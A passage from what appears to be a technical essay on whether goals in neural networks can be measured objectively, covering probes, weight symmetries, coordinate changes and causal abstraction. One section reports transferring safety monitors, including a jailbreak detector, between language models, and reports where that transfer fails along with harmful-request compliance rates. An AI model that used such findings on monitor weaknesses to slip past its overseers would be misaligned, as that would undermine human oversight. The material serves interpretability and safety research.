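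### Looking for cheese and finding something yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score such as MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

One argument for this view is that goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Experiments can distinguish many such goals, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece and seeing whether the mouse loses interest. No finite series of experiments will separate every pair of goals, but that limits what we can learn about the mouse and doesn't show that there is no fact about which goal it has.

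They have two further arguments against looking for goals inside a system. The first is from multiple realizability, the idea that very different mechanisms can produce the same mental state. Two systems may both seek cheese but have no recognisable internal similarity, and a single system may contain several algorithms that lead it to cheese. A probe trained to detect cheese-seeking in one system may therefore fail in another.

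The second argument uses the idea that a system's surroundings may partly determine its goal, a point Chalmers also makes. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut may think she is flying to the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus.

Both arguments count against probes that look only at a system's internals, but neither shows that goals depend on an observer. Whether the yellow thing is cheese is a fact about the maze that anyone can check. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so examining the skin isn't always enough to identify it, but whether someone has sunburn isn't a matter of perspective. Multiple realizability makes goals harder but not impossible to detect, because a good enough probe could learn what the different mechanisms share. If networks are exact rewritings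 of each other, one can use algebra to find what they share.

### A thousand networks at chance

Rajcic and Søgaard support their argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks, which they treated as two goals. Each task was to separate two clouds of points, whose centres and spreads differed between the tasks. A straight boundary could separate the clouds perfectly, so every network could learn its task. Rajcic and Søgaard then tested whether a linear and a nonlinear probe could identify the task each network had learned from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, both probes performed at chance.

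They accept that the probes might be at fault, but think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly, and that a goal can take so many forms in the weights that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. This doesn't follow, because a network's symmetries can change its raw weights without changing what it computes.

The mouse with two weights, which computes f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, is an example. Suppose we train some copies to seek cheese, which requires a product of 1, and others to avoid it, which requires a product of −1. Depending on their random starting points, half of the seekers end with the weights (1, 1) and half with (−1, −1), while the avoiders are split between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each weight is positive in half of the seekers and half of the avoiders, so neither weight alone identifies a mouse's task, and a linear probe fitted by least squares gives both a coefficient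 of zero. But the sign of their product identifies every mouse's task.

In a wider linear network, any invertible matrix can mix the hidden units, as D did for the robot mouse, without changing the product W₂W₁ of the two weight matrices. A nonlinear probe could in principle learn to compute this product, but each entry of the product is a sum over all the hidden units, and the probe would have to learn this from at most 1,000 examples. Both probes received the same scrambled weights, so their failure is weak evidence that the weights contain nothing to find.

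The experiment needed a control in which the probe reads quantities that rewriting can't change. A linear network with one hidden layer and biases b₁ and b₂ computes

f(x) = W₂W₁x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

so the product W₂W₁ and the combined bias W₂b₁ + b₂ describe its function completely. If a probe on these two quantities identified the task, the chance result would have come from the way the weights were written down. If it failed as well, the likeliest explanation would be that the two tasks had led to much the same function, perhaps because one boundary happened to separate both pairs of clouds. In that case the networks would have had no difference in "goal" to detect. Rajcic and Søgaard don't report how many layers their networks had. With only one there would be no hidden units to scramble, and this second explanation would become more plausible.

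### What a probe can read from products

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, in effect ran this control on much larger models. They used LoRA fine-tuning, which stores each weight change as a product of two factors. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2,046 times on different selections from ten classes of images, then trained small networks to predict from the LoRA weights which classes were in each selection. They also trained small networks to predict attributes such as facial hair from the LoRA weights of 3,900 versions, each fine-tuned to draw one celebrity. The table gives accuracy on models that were not used to train the small networks.

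| What the small network reads | Image classes | Number of classes | Celebrity attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 49.6% | 20.9% | 72.4% |
| Factors after rotation to match a template | 87.8% | 35.2% | 87.2% |
| Singular values of the product | 65.6% | 73.1% | 77.3% |
| The whole product | 88.9% | 31.6% | 89.1% |
| Factors, through layers that respect the symmetry | 90.4% | 46.8% | 91.3% |

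The first and fourth rows use the same simple kind of network. With the raw factors it did no better than a coin flip at naming the image classes, and with the product it was right almost 89% of the time. (The 72.4% for celebrities probably comes from always guessing the more common answer, since it didn't vary between runs.) In another test, the network predicted how well a model's pictures matched their prompts. With raw factors, its mean squared error was 0.047 on the models it had trained on and 0.988 on new ones, where always guessing the average would give about 1. It had apparently memorised details of each factorization that had nothing to do with the model's behaviour, which may also be why it failed on the image classes.

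The third row shows that an invariant quantity can still leave out information about what a model has learned. Singular values measure how strongly the product acts along each of its main directions, and they are the same for every factorization. But they omit the directions themselves, so reversing the sign of the whole product can ruin the model without changing them. They were the best guide to how many classes a model had learned but did poorly at identifying which ones. A probe may therefore fail because it was given the wrong invariant quantity.

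Multiplying the factors out is expensive for large models. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, instead convert every factorization to one standard form. They write each factor as a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 times a small square matrix, multiply the two small matrices together, and take the singular value decomposition of the result. This gives the LoRA update as a sum

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

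in which each term reads the direction v, writes the direction u and has strength σ. All factorizations of one update give the same terms, apart from some freedom over signs and ties. Han and colleagues measured success by how often a classifier gives a higher score to a model with some attribute than to a model without it, so chance is 50%. For celebrity attributes, a simple network scored 51.6% with the raw factors, and their method scored 89.6%. Raw factors weren't always useless, however. From them, the simple network could predict a language model's accuracy on a set of science questions with a correlation of 0.72, against 0.99 for the standard form.

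Neither method removes every symmetry. The directions u and v are still in the coordinates of the original model, and the probes can compare them only because all the fine-tuned versions in a collection share that model. Networks that start from different random weights have no common coordinates. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) addresses part of this problem with an encoder that gives the same output however the hidden units are shuffled, though the continuous symmetries of attention aren't built in. The encoder was tested on the weights of small networks that had each learned to reproduce a single picture. It identified the digit in 98.18% of cases and, for pictures of clothing, the type of clothing in 85.33%. Arghal and colleagues avoided the problem when they looked for a goal square in a language model, because all their activations came from one network and so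 shared coordinates.

These results make chance performance weaker evidence that goals are not directly encoded, but they don't show that anyone can read a goal from weights. Results for language were much weaker than for images. Putterman and colleagues' best method was only 62.5% accurate at identifying which question sources a language model had trained on, and Han and colleagues scored 61.3% on a similar task with categories of emotion. More importantly, all these probes recovered facts about training data or performance. We can't conclude that a model is trying to do anything from the fact that it trained on pictures of churches or that it separates two clouds of points.

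### Speeds, temperatures and goals

A defender of objective goals can accept that goals depend on a frame but deny that this makes them subjective. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. The two figures don't conflict, because anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Some quantities are also the same in both frames, such as how much faster this passenger is moving than a seated one.

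Davidson used a similar comparison for beliefs and desires. He thought that different interpretations could make equally good sense of everything a person says and does, but that this was no more worrying than having two temperature scales. Water freezes at 0° Celsius and 32° Fahrenheit, and we use numbers to keep track of temperatures much as we use our own sentences to keep track of other people's thoughts. Pietroski (1994) explains in *A Defense of Derangement* that although there is no fact about which temperature scale is correct, it doesn't follow that there is no fact about the temperature.

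One of Davidson's examples, which Pietroski quotes, is directly about goals. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 describe how much someone values three options, so do −17, −2 and 13, which we get by multiplying each number by 15 and subtracting 32. The step from the first option to the second is as big as the step from the second to the third on both scales, so that equality can be a fact about the person, but the 3-to-1 ratio between the third option and the first can't be, because it holds only on the original scale.

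The philosopher Piers Rawling, a former student of Davidson's, objects that for interpretations in general, no rule converts one complete interpretation of a person into another the way multiplying by three converts yards into feet. Davidson didn't claim that there was one. Rawling's deeper objection is that the comparison needs something that stays fixed. Changing scales of length doesn't change the objects or which of them is longer, but changing interpretations changes the beliefs themselves. The beliefs may not even correspond one to one, since the same movement may be a signal on one interpretation and a mere scratch on another, with fewer beliefs and desires behind it. Rawling argues that only the person's dispositions to behave stay fixed. He infers that if Davidson were right about indeterminacy, there would be no beliefs or desires.

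That inference seems too strong. An interpretationist can say that to have a desire, relative to a way of interpreting, is just to have suitable dispositions. But Rawling's point about the missing rule matters for goals, where a rule connects some frames but not others.

Changing the units of a utility function is an easy case, and so is changing how likely an observer initially thought agents were. In Orseau and colleagues' test, the straight run to the magenta balloon gave odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent for an observer who started with even odds. An observer who started at 1,000 to 1 against would finish at about 0.94 to 1. Either observer can work out the other's verdict without looking at the path again.

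This stops working when the frames contain different hypotheses. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the path that turned from the magenta balloon to the green one got a very different score. No formula converts the old score into the new one, so one has to compute the new score from the path itself. Kenton and colleagues' actor and critic are an intermediate case, because one can derive the coarse causal graph, which has one agent, from the detailed graph, which has two, but not the other way round.

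The two thermostats show why no general rule can convert verdicts about goals from one frame to another. In a frame where any steady output counts as pursuing a goal, the broken thermostat and a working one set to 20° both have the goal of 20°. In a frame that also requires a response to the room's temperature, only the working one does. The rule would have to convert the first frame's "yes" into "yes" for the working thermostat and "no" for the broken one.

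So Davidson's comparison covers only some goal frames. Without a rule for converting one ascription into the other, two ascriptions aren't the same fact in different notation, but both can still be facts. Sugar dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, and any chemist can confirm both facts even though no formula derives one from the other. Similarly, "This thermostat pursues 20°, relative to frame F" can be objective, although the question of what the thermostat pursues apart from any frame may have no answer. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They don't object to people using measures of goal-directedness as tools, as long as they make the modelling assumptions explicit and use the measures only in suitable settings.

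This view requires a frame precise enough that two people applying it separately get the same result. MEG meets this requirement once someone has specified the causal model, the candidate utility functions and the situations to average over. The frames Abel and colleagues describe don't meet it yet, because without a definition two observers can't be sure they are using the same frame.

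## What survives a linear change of coordinates?

When two observers describe a layer in coordinates that differ by a known invertible matrix, each can translate the other's claims exactly. Linear changes of coordinates are therefore a good test for two claims that researchers often make about goals. One is that "the model represents goal G linearly", which usually means that a linear probe can read G from an activation, or that adding some fixed vector makes the model pursue G. The other is that "goals G and H are similar inside the model", and the usual evidence for it is a high cosine similarity between such vectors for G and H.

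### Reading, steering and deleting a goal

When a matrix D turns every activation h into Dh, a steering vector v becomes Dv and a probe p becomes pD⁻¹. The probe's reading of the vector, pv, therefore stays the same. The inner product of two steering vectors u and v changes from uᵀv to uᵀDᵀDv, and these are equal for every pair only if D is a rotation or a reflection. Lengths and angles are computed from inner products, so most changes of coordinates alter both.

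Yao and colleagues group common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. The table below applies their grouping to goals, and "rotation" in it includes reflections.

| Claim | Any invertible D | Rotation with uniform scaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| This probe gives this vector a reading of 2 | survives | survives | survives |
| The vectors for goals F, G and H lie in one plane | survives | survives | survives |
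| The vectors for G and H are at right angles | fails | survives | survives |
| The vector for G has length 5 | fails | fails | survives |

A probe alone doesn't determine a steering vector, although software stores both in the same format and researchers often use one as the other. Suppose the robot mouse's layer holds (c, w + c) instead of (c, w). The probe for the cheese's side is (1, 0) in both cases, but moving the cheese now pushes the activation along (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). A rule that converted probes into vectors would need to return two different vectors for the same probe. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only conversion rule that respects every linear change of coordinates turns every probe into the zero vector.

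The same problem affects attempts to delete a goal. The usual method is orthogonal projection, which subtracts from an activation its component along v:

h → h − v(vᵀh)/(vᵀv)

In the original mouse, the cheese direction is (1, 0), so deleting it leaves (0, w). The readout (2, 1) then gives w, and the mouse turns toward the wider passage. In the rewritten mouse, which holds (c + w, w), the cheese direction is also (1, 0), and deleting it leaves the same (0, w). But its readout is (2, −1), which gives −w, so this mouse turns toward the narrower passage. The two mice always turn opposite ways after the deletion, although they behaved identically before it.

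Orthogonal projection uses vᵀ as a probe, and vᵀ doesn't transform as a probe should. If a researcher supplies a proper probe p, the deletion becomes

h → h − v(ph)/(pv)

In new coordinates this gives Dh − Dv(ph)/(pv), which is D times the old result. For the rewritten mouse, the matching probe is (1, −1), which gives c. Subtracting c times (1, 0) from (c + w, w) leaves (w, w), and the output is 2w − w = w, as in the original.

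The researcher still has to choose p, and a well-defined deletion can remove the wrong thing. For example, pairing (1, 0) with the probe (1, 1) in the original mouse would give −w, whatever coordinates were used. Orthogonal projection used this same pair in the rewritten mouse, without anyone choosing it.

*LEACE* (2023) computes the pair v and p from data. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a concept if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. It then finds the smallest mean-square change to the activations that makes these averages equal. For a concept with two values, v is the difference between the two average activations and p is vᵀΣ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The resulting projection is usually not orthogonal. It is the smallest change under every inner product, so it doesn't depend on how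 length is measured. For the mouse, if all four combinations of cheese and wall are equally common, the method finds the probe (1, 0) in the original coordinates and (1, −1) in the rewritten ones.

The pair does depend on the data. If the cheese is in the wider passage in 75% of mazes, the method turns (c, w) into (0, w − c/2), because part of the wall signal now helps predict the cheese. A nonlinear probe could still recover the cheese's side, since w − c/2 is 0.5 or −1.5 when the cheese is on the right and −0.5 or 1.5 when it is on the left.

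Orthogonal projection is sometimes an appropriate way to delete a goal. The standard change of coordinates for a transformer's residual stream is a rotation, which preserves the projection, so deleting a goal there has the same effect on every network that such rotations produce. An attention head's queries and keys allow far more changes of coordinates, so the effect of deleting a goal there may differ between the resulting networks.

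### Networks that give the same outputs

In these examples, the second network is a rewritten version of the first. But two networks trained separately, from different starting points, might also give the same outputs. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that the final layers of two such networks can differ only by a change of coordinates.

Let h(x) be the first network's final activation on input x, with d entries, and let W be the readout matrix that turns it into scores, one for each possible output. Let h\*(x) and W\* be the same for the second network. Suppose the scores agree on every input, so that W\*h\*(x) = Wh(x). Suppose also that the first network's activations span the whole space and that both readout matrices have rank d. Pick d independent rows of W to form a square matrix W_d, and the corresponding rows of W\* to form W\*_d, which are then independent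 too. Both matrices have inverses, and

h\*(x) = (W\*_d)⁻¹ W_d h(x)

The same matrix therefore converts every activation of one network into the corresponding activation of the other. If the readout includes biases, the activations may also differ by a constant shift, which makes the relation affine. A similar result holds for language models, which turn scores into probabilities, as long as the differences between rows of the readout also span the space.

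The list of known symmetries may be incomplete for a whole network, but under these conditions it is complete for the final layer. If a linear probe can decode a goal from the final layer of one network, a linear probe can decode it from the final layer of every network with the same outputs.

The condition on rank matters. The robot mouse has two hidden numbers but only one output, so its readout has rank 1. A second mouse could have a layer that holds (c + cw, w − 2cw) and use the same readout, (2, 1). Its output would be 2c + 2cw + w − 2cw = 2c + w, the same as the original mouse's. With the wall on the left, its activation is (2, −1) or (−2, 3). Halfway between these is (0, 1), which is one of its activations with the wall on the right, so no linear probe can tell the two sides apart. The claim "the network represents the wall linearly" is therefore true only of the original mouse, although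 both mice give the same outputs in all four situations. Language models usually have plenty of outputs. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens using activations of at most 1,600 numbers.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, work out what remains fixed when conditions like this fail, even if the two models have activations of different sizes. A linear map then relates only the parts of the activations that affect the scores, and the other parts can differ in any way. In the mouse, the part that affects the scores is the single number 2c + w. Its sign always gives the cheese's side, so a linear probe can find the cheese in both mice but the wall in only one.

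Marconato and colleagues consider how a language model represents questions about a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model represents a question linearly if a single affine map takes its activation after any text s to its activation after s followed by the question, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on the activation after s can then predict how strongly the model would favour "yes" over "no" if asked the question. They prove that either all models with the same next-token probabilities have this property or none do, provided that it involves only the parts of the activations that affect the next-token scores.

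One could ask a similar question about a goal, such as "Is the assistant trying to please the user?" If the conditions held, the claim that the model represents this goal linearly would be well defined, and the model's outputs would determine whether it was true. A realist about goals may find this disappointing, because the probe would predict how the model would answer the question, and that answer could be wrong about what the model is trying to do.

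Real models never have exactly the same outputs, and two models with nearly the same outputs can have activations that no linear map relates. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs such pairs. It measures the difference between two models' outputs by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and shows that this divergence can be made as small as one likes. The models in each pair differ on unlikely answers. For example, two image classifiers might both give "cat" a probability near 1 for the same picture, while one ranks "dog" second and the other ranks "truck" second. This difference adds little to the divergence, but it requires the activations to be arranged quite differently. The paper also reports signs of the same mechanism in classifiers trained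 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some of these classifiers performed about equally well but had clearly dissimilar representations.

Lee and Kondor have a theorem for approximate agreement, but it concerns the scores, not the probabilities. If the scores differ by at most ε² in mean square, a linear map matches the activations to within ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the second readout matrix (the smallest factor by which it scales any direction). This is consistent with the other result, since the scores for "dog" and "truck" can differ greatly while both probabilities are close to zero. Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance, based on differences between log probabilities, for which closeness does imply similar representations.

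All these theorems concern the final layer. Lee and Kondor accept that the symmetries of earlier layers need not be exactly affine, so a goal could be represented linearly in the middle layers of one model but not in those of another with the same outputs. Most experiments that look for goals use activations from these middle layers.

### Probes that work in any linear coordinates

To test whether a network represents a goal, a researcher has to decide how powerful a probe to allow, because one that is too powerful may compute the answer itself. Lee and Kondor therefore require a family of probes to have only finitely many adjustable coefficients and to contain every sum and multiple of its members. The family must also be stable, meaning that replacing h with Dh + b in any probe gives another probe in the family. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the only such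 families of continuous probes are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

A polynomial keeps its degree under an invertible linear change of coordinates. For example, replacing x with ax + b in x² gives a²x² + 2abx + b², which is still a polynomial of degree 2. But rescaling x in sin(x) gives sin(2x), sin(3x) and so on, none of which is a linear combination of the others, so no finite set of functions can be combined linearly to produce them all. Linear probes with a bias are polynomials of degree 1, and probes of degree 2 add squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

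The cheese is in the narrower passage exactly when the product cw is −1. This is a property of degree 2, and no linear probe on (c, w) can detect it. Lee and Kondor tested a problem of the same form. They hid two signals, each +1 or −1, in vectors of 64 numbers and used probes to tell whether the signals matched. Linear probes were right 50.1% of the time and quadratic probes 100%. They also probed a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters for whether a subject and verb agree in number. They scored these probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear combination of readings from the two words scored 0.755, while the product of two weighted sums of the readings scored 0.955.

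An affine change of coordinates never changes the lowest degree at which a probe can read a property exactly. The claim that a network represents one goal at degree 1 and another only at degree 2 therefore doesn't depend on which of these coordinate systems we use. But the claim that a goal depends on only a few units does. When Lee and Kondor moved a fitted quadratic probe into new coordinates, its scores before and after the move matched to about ten decimal places. When they restricted the probe to the same 50 products of units in both coordinate systems, its predictions became far worse after the move than always guessing the average.

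The theorem is less restrictive than it may sound. Small neural networks of a fixed width are also stable under affine maps, because their first layer can absorb the change. The theorem doesn't cover them because adding two such networks generally produces a wider one, so they don't form a family in the required sense. A stable family also doesn't guarantee that training will find the same probe in every set of coordinates. Yao and colleagues point out that the common practice of penalising large probe weights makes the fitted probe stable only under rotations.

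To compare models, Lee and Kondor look only at what a collection of linear probes can detect. They treat activations as the same if they differ only along directions that no probe responds to. They prove that if corresponding probes in two models give the same reading on every input, the resulting spaces are the same up to one natural linear map, even if one model has much larger activations than the other.

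They used this idea to move safety monitors from one model to another. They trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, ran the same unlabelled texts through a second model, and used the paired activations to fit a map between the two. They used labels for the second model only to check the results. The table gives AUROC for five of the monitors.

| Monitor | Qwen-7B (original) | Qwen-14B | Mistral-7B | Model with random weights |
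|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most of the monitors worked nearly as well on Mistral, a model from another company, but the one for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training) lost most of its accuracy. Lee and Kondor also generated eight answers to each prompt and used the transferred probes to choose among them. This reduced the share of harmful requests that Mistral complied with from 73.8% to 58.4%.

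These results don't follow from the equivalence theorem, since Qwen and Mistral give different outputs. The results are evidence that separately trained models can still share linear structure. Here the models mostly share information about the text, such as whether it is toxic, and none of the monitors was meant to detect the model's own goals.

A collection of probes can also miss things that both models represent. When the collection had no probe for privacy violations, transferring one to Mistral through the shared space gave an AUROC of 0.677, while a map fitted to the complete activations gave 0.929. Lee and Kondor count the lower score as an advantage because their method also shows that the collection covers only 1.4% of the new probe's direction. That warning is useful, but the higher score shows that Mistral's activations did contain the information. A goal that fails to transfer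 through a shared space may therefore still be present in the second model.

### When are two goals similar?

The equivalence theorem limits what cosines can show about a model's function. If two vectors point in neither the same nor opposite directions, some invertible D gives them any chosen cosine strictly between −1 and 1. If "similar" just means a high cosine, then "goals G and H are similar inside the model" can't be a fact about the model's function unless the architecture rules out that D.

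Cain also changed the coordinates just before the final readout of a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Every prediction stayed the same, as in his earlier test on handwritten digits, while the cosines changed by 0.050 on average, compared with 0.133 for the digits. The overlap between lists of ten nearest neighbours was about 0.72 in both tests. Cain concludes that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed, but this overlap is the number of neighbours the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. A value of 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed, so about 16% changed.

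The size of the effect depends on D. Cain varied the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which D stretches the space. At a ratio of 1, D only rotates and scales, so the cosines stayed the same. At a ratio of 20, they changed by 0.08 on average, and 37% of activations had a different nearest neighbour. A more extreme D would always give larger changes, so these figures don't estimate how wrong a typical published cosine is. Cain also altered only one layer at a time, in fairly small networks.

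He suggests fixing the coordinates by whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. This replaces uᵀv with uᵀΣ⁻¹v. Because Σ changes with the coordinates, the cosine is the same in all of them. But a whitened cosine is defined only relative to a set of inputs. For the mouse's cheese and wall directions, it is 0 in both the original and the rewritten network if the four situations are equally common, and −0.5 if the cheese is in the wider passage in 75% of mazes.

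Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose an inner product based on meaning, requiring that concepts that can vary independently be at right angles. They add this requirement because a language model's training objective depends only on its output probabilities, and so doesn't determine a unique inner product. Gender and language can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not independent, because a word can't undergo both at once.

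Each word has a row in the readout matrix, which one can write as a vector γ. Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one independent concept says little about another. This leads them to the inner product

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where u and v are differences between word vectors and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. It is a form of whitening that uses the model's vocabulary in place of a sample of inputs, and it gives the same value in any linear coordinates.

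It also supplies the missing conversion from probes to steering vectors. The difference between the word vectors for "queen" and "king" works as a probe, because applying it to an activation measures how much more likely the model is to output "queen" than "king". Multiplying that difference by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a vector that transforms as a steering vector should. Park and colleagues estimated the gender direction from many such word pairs in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and converted it this way. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As they added more of the vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five. The vector hardly changed the likelihood of "King" relative to "king", which suggests that it had not simply disrupted the output.

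Of the 27 concepts they tested, 26 seemed to have a consistent direction, and most pairs were nearly at right angles. The right angles are weaker evidence than they look, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of this model, typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in size. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, "even at places they should not". The exceptions are more informative, such as capitalisation, which was noticeably related to several of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns.

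Another difficulty is that the method determines which goals are unrelated but not how similar related goals are. It requires independent concepts to be at right angles, which leaves d numbers undetermined, one for the length of each concept. Park and colleagues choose these lengths for convenience. Suppose goal G combines two independent concepts in equal parts, and goal H combines the first with the reverse of the second. If both concepts have length 1, the cosine between G and H is 0. If the first has length 2 instead, the cosine is 0.6. The method also needs pairs of words that differ only in the concept, and few goals have such pairs. Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers for later work.

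Another approach is to compare the effects of two vectors. For the keys of an attention head, Yao and colleagues propose replacing the cosine with the average squared change in attention scores when one key replaces another. For goals, one could add the vectors for G and H separately to the same final activation and compare the changes in output, Wu and Wv, which don't depend on the coordinates. In the mouse, moving the cheese to the right and moving the wall to the left both push the output toward "right", so this test would count their vectors as pointing the same way, although one carries information about food and the other about walls. Two goals that are similar in this sense affect behaviour similarly but may differ in content.

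## Can any goal be found if every relabelling is allowed?

One can also relabel an activation nonlinearly, by switching to polar coordinates or by bending and twisting the space in any reversible way. As with the matrix D, the outputs stay the same if the next layer first undoes the change. Very few facts about a network's internals remain true under every smooth, reversible change.

### Ranks and shapes

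Close to any given activation, a smooth layer acts almost like a matrix. New coordinates before and after the layer multiply this matrix on both sides by invertible matrices, which can turn it into any other matrix of the same size and rank. If a layer of 512 numbers passes on only 22 independent directions, so that its rank is 22, no choice of coordinates can hide that, but nothing else about the layer survives locally. (In a chain of layers, the ranks of several layers combined survive too.)

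The mouse that seeks cheese has the readout (2, 1), and the mouse that runs away from it has (−2, 1). Both have rank 1. If we describe the first mouse's layer by (2c + w, w) and the other's by (−2c + w, w), both readouts become (1, 0), and each mouse turns right when its unit 1 is positive. Both readouts are now also sparse, meaning they have few nonzero weights. Researchers often treat sparse connections as a sign that they have found the real parts of a mechanism. If every relabelling is allowed, sparsity carries no information, because any layer is sparse in some coordinates.

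Slightly more survives relabelling if we look at a whole layer and not just the neighbourhood of one activation. Suppose one function sends 1, 2 and 3 to one value and 4 and 5 to another, while a second function sends 1, 2, 3 and 4 to one value and 5 to another. Both reduce five values to two, but no renaming of inputs and outputs turns one function into the other, because renaming can't change how many inputs share an output. The sets of inputs that share an output, called level sets, have sizes 3 and 2 for the first function and 4 and 1 for the second, and renaming preserves only these sizes.

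For smooth functions of continuous quantities, a smooth reversible relabelling can change size, since it can stretch a short interval into an infinite line. But it can't turn a line into a circle, so it still matters whether the activations that a layer sends to zero form a line, a circle or two circles. The global features that survive relabelling are therefore topological, meaning that they concern this kind of shape.

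None of this looks much like a goal. A claim about a goal needs inputs and outputs that keep their meaning, so suppose we may relabel only the hidden layer. For the activations that actually occur, the only facts that hold under every relabelling are what the network does in each situation and which situations the layer fails to distinguish. A mouse whose layer carried no information about the wall would therefore differ from the original mouse under every relabelling. But the original mouse has a different activation for each of its four situations, so the only fact about those activations that holds under every relabelling is how the mouse behaves.

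### Matching a network to an algorithm

In causal abstraction, researchers use interventions to test whether a network implements a hypothesised algorithm. They treat both as causal models and check whether changing a part of one has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the other. To find the corresponding parts, they use an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Each variable has its own slice of the translated activation.

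The usual test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces a slice with its value from a run on another input, translates the result back into an ordinary activation and completes the run. The experimenter also makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the two outputs match.

The obvious algorithm for the mouse is to find the cheese's side and turn that way. The variable c already holds the cheese's side, so no translation is needed. If the activation is (1, 1) and we copy in c = −1 from another run, the output 2c + w becomes −1 and the mouse turns left, as the algorithm specifies. The network also matches the algorithm under every other swap.

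Now consider an algorithm with a different goal, which is to take the passage of a target width, either wide or narrow. It uses the cheese only as a cue for setting the target, which is wide if the cheese is in the wider passage and narrow otherwise. Let m = +1 when the target is wide and m = −1 when it is narrow. Then m = cw, and the algorithm turns right when mw is positive. Since mw = cw² = c, it always makes the same turn as the mouse.

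| Cheese | Wall | h = (c, w) | Translated, (m, w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | left | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| right | right | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| left | left | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| left | right | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The translation only has to swap the two activations with w = −1. A smooth map can do this by rotating a disc centred on (0, −1) by half a turn, with the rotation fading to zero before it reaches the other two activations.

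Suppose the cheese is on the right and the wall is on the left, so the target is wide. We copy in m = −1 from a run where the cheese was in the narrower passage. This gives (−1, 1), which translates back to h = (−1, 1). The output is −1, and the mouse turns left into the narrower passage, as the algorithm does. The other swaps also succeed, because every combination of m and w translates back to one of the four ordinary activations. The test therefore supports the claim that the mouse is pursuing a passage of a certain width exactly as well as it supports the claim that the mouse is pursuing cheese. However, no linear alignment map could pass the test for the width algorithm.

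### A theorem about every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- From every layer, each possible output is the clear winner for at least one activation.
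- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, some alignment map makes the network match that algorithm under every intervention built from values that actual inputs produce.

The proof relies on each layer having uncountably many possible activations, of which only countably many can arise from actual inputs. This makes it possible to choose a map under which each translated coordinate alone identifies the whole activation, and therefore the input. Any variable of the algorithm can then be read from any one coordinate. An intervention combines coordinates from different inputs. Most of these combinations never occur in ordinary runs, so the map can translate each one back to an unused activation from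 which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Enough such activations always exist, because an activation that clearly produces an output is surrounded by others that produce the same output.

So the map itself stores the algorithm's answer to each intervention, much as Block's machine stores its conversations. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The map in the proof doesn't have to be continuous. But requiring it to be smooth wouldn't prevent the overfitting when there are only finitely many inputs, because in two or more dimensions a smooth reversible map can carry any finite set of points to any other set of the same size.

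### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tested this by training reversible neural networks to serve as alignment maps. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to determine whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether these two answers agreed. With non-linear maps, the match to an algorithm that makes both comparisons was nearly perfect in every layer, while with linear maps it became much worse in the third layer. Even when the small network was untrained and had random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50%.

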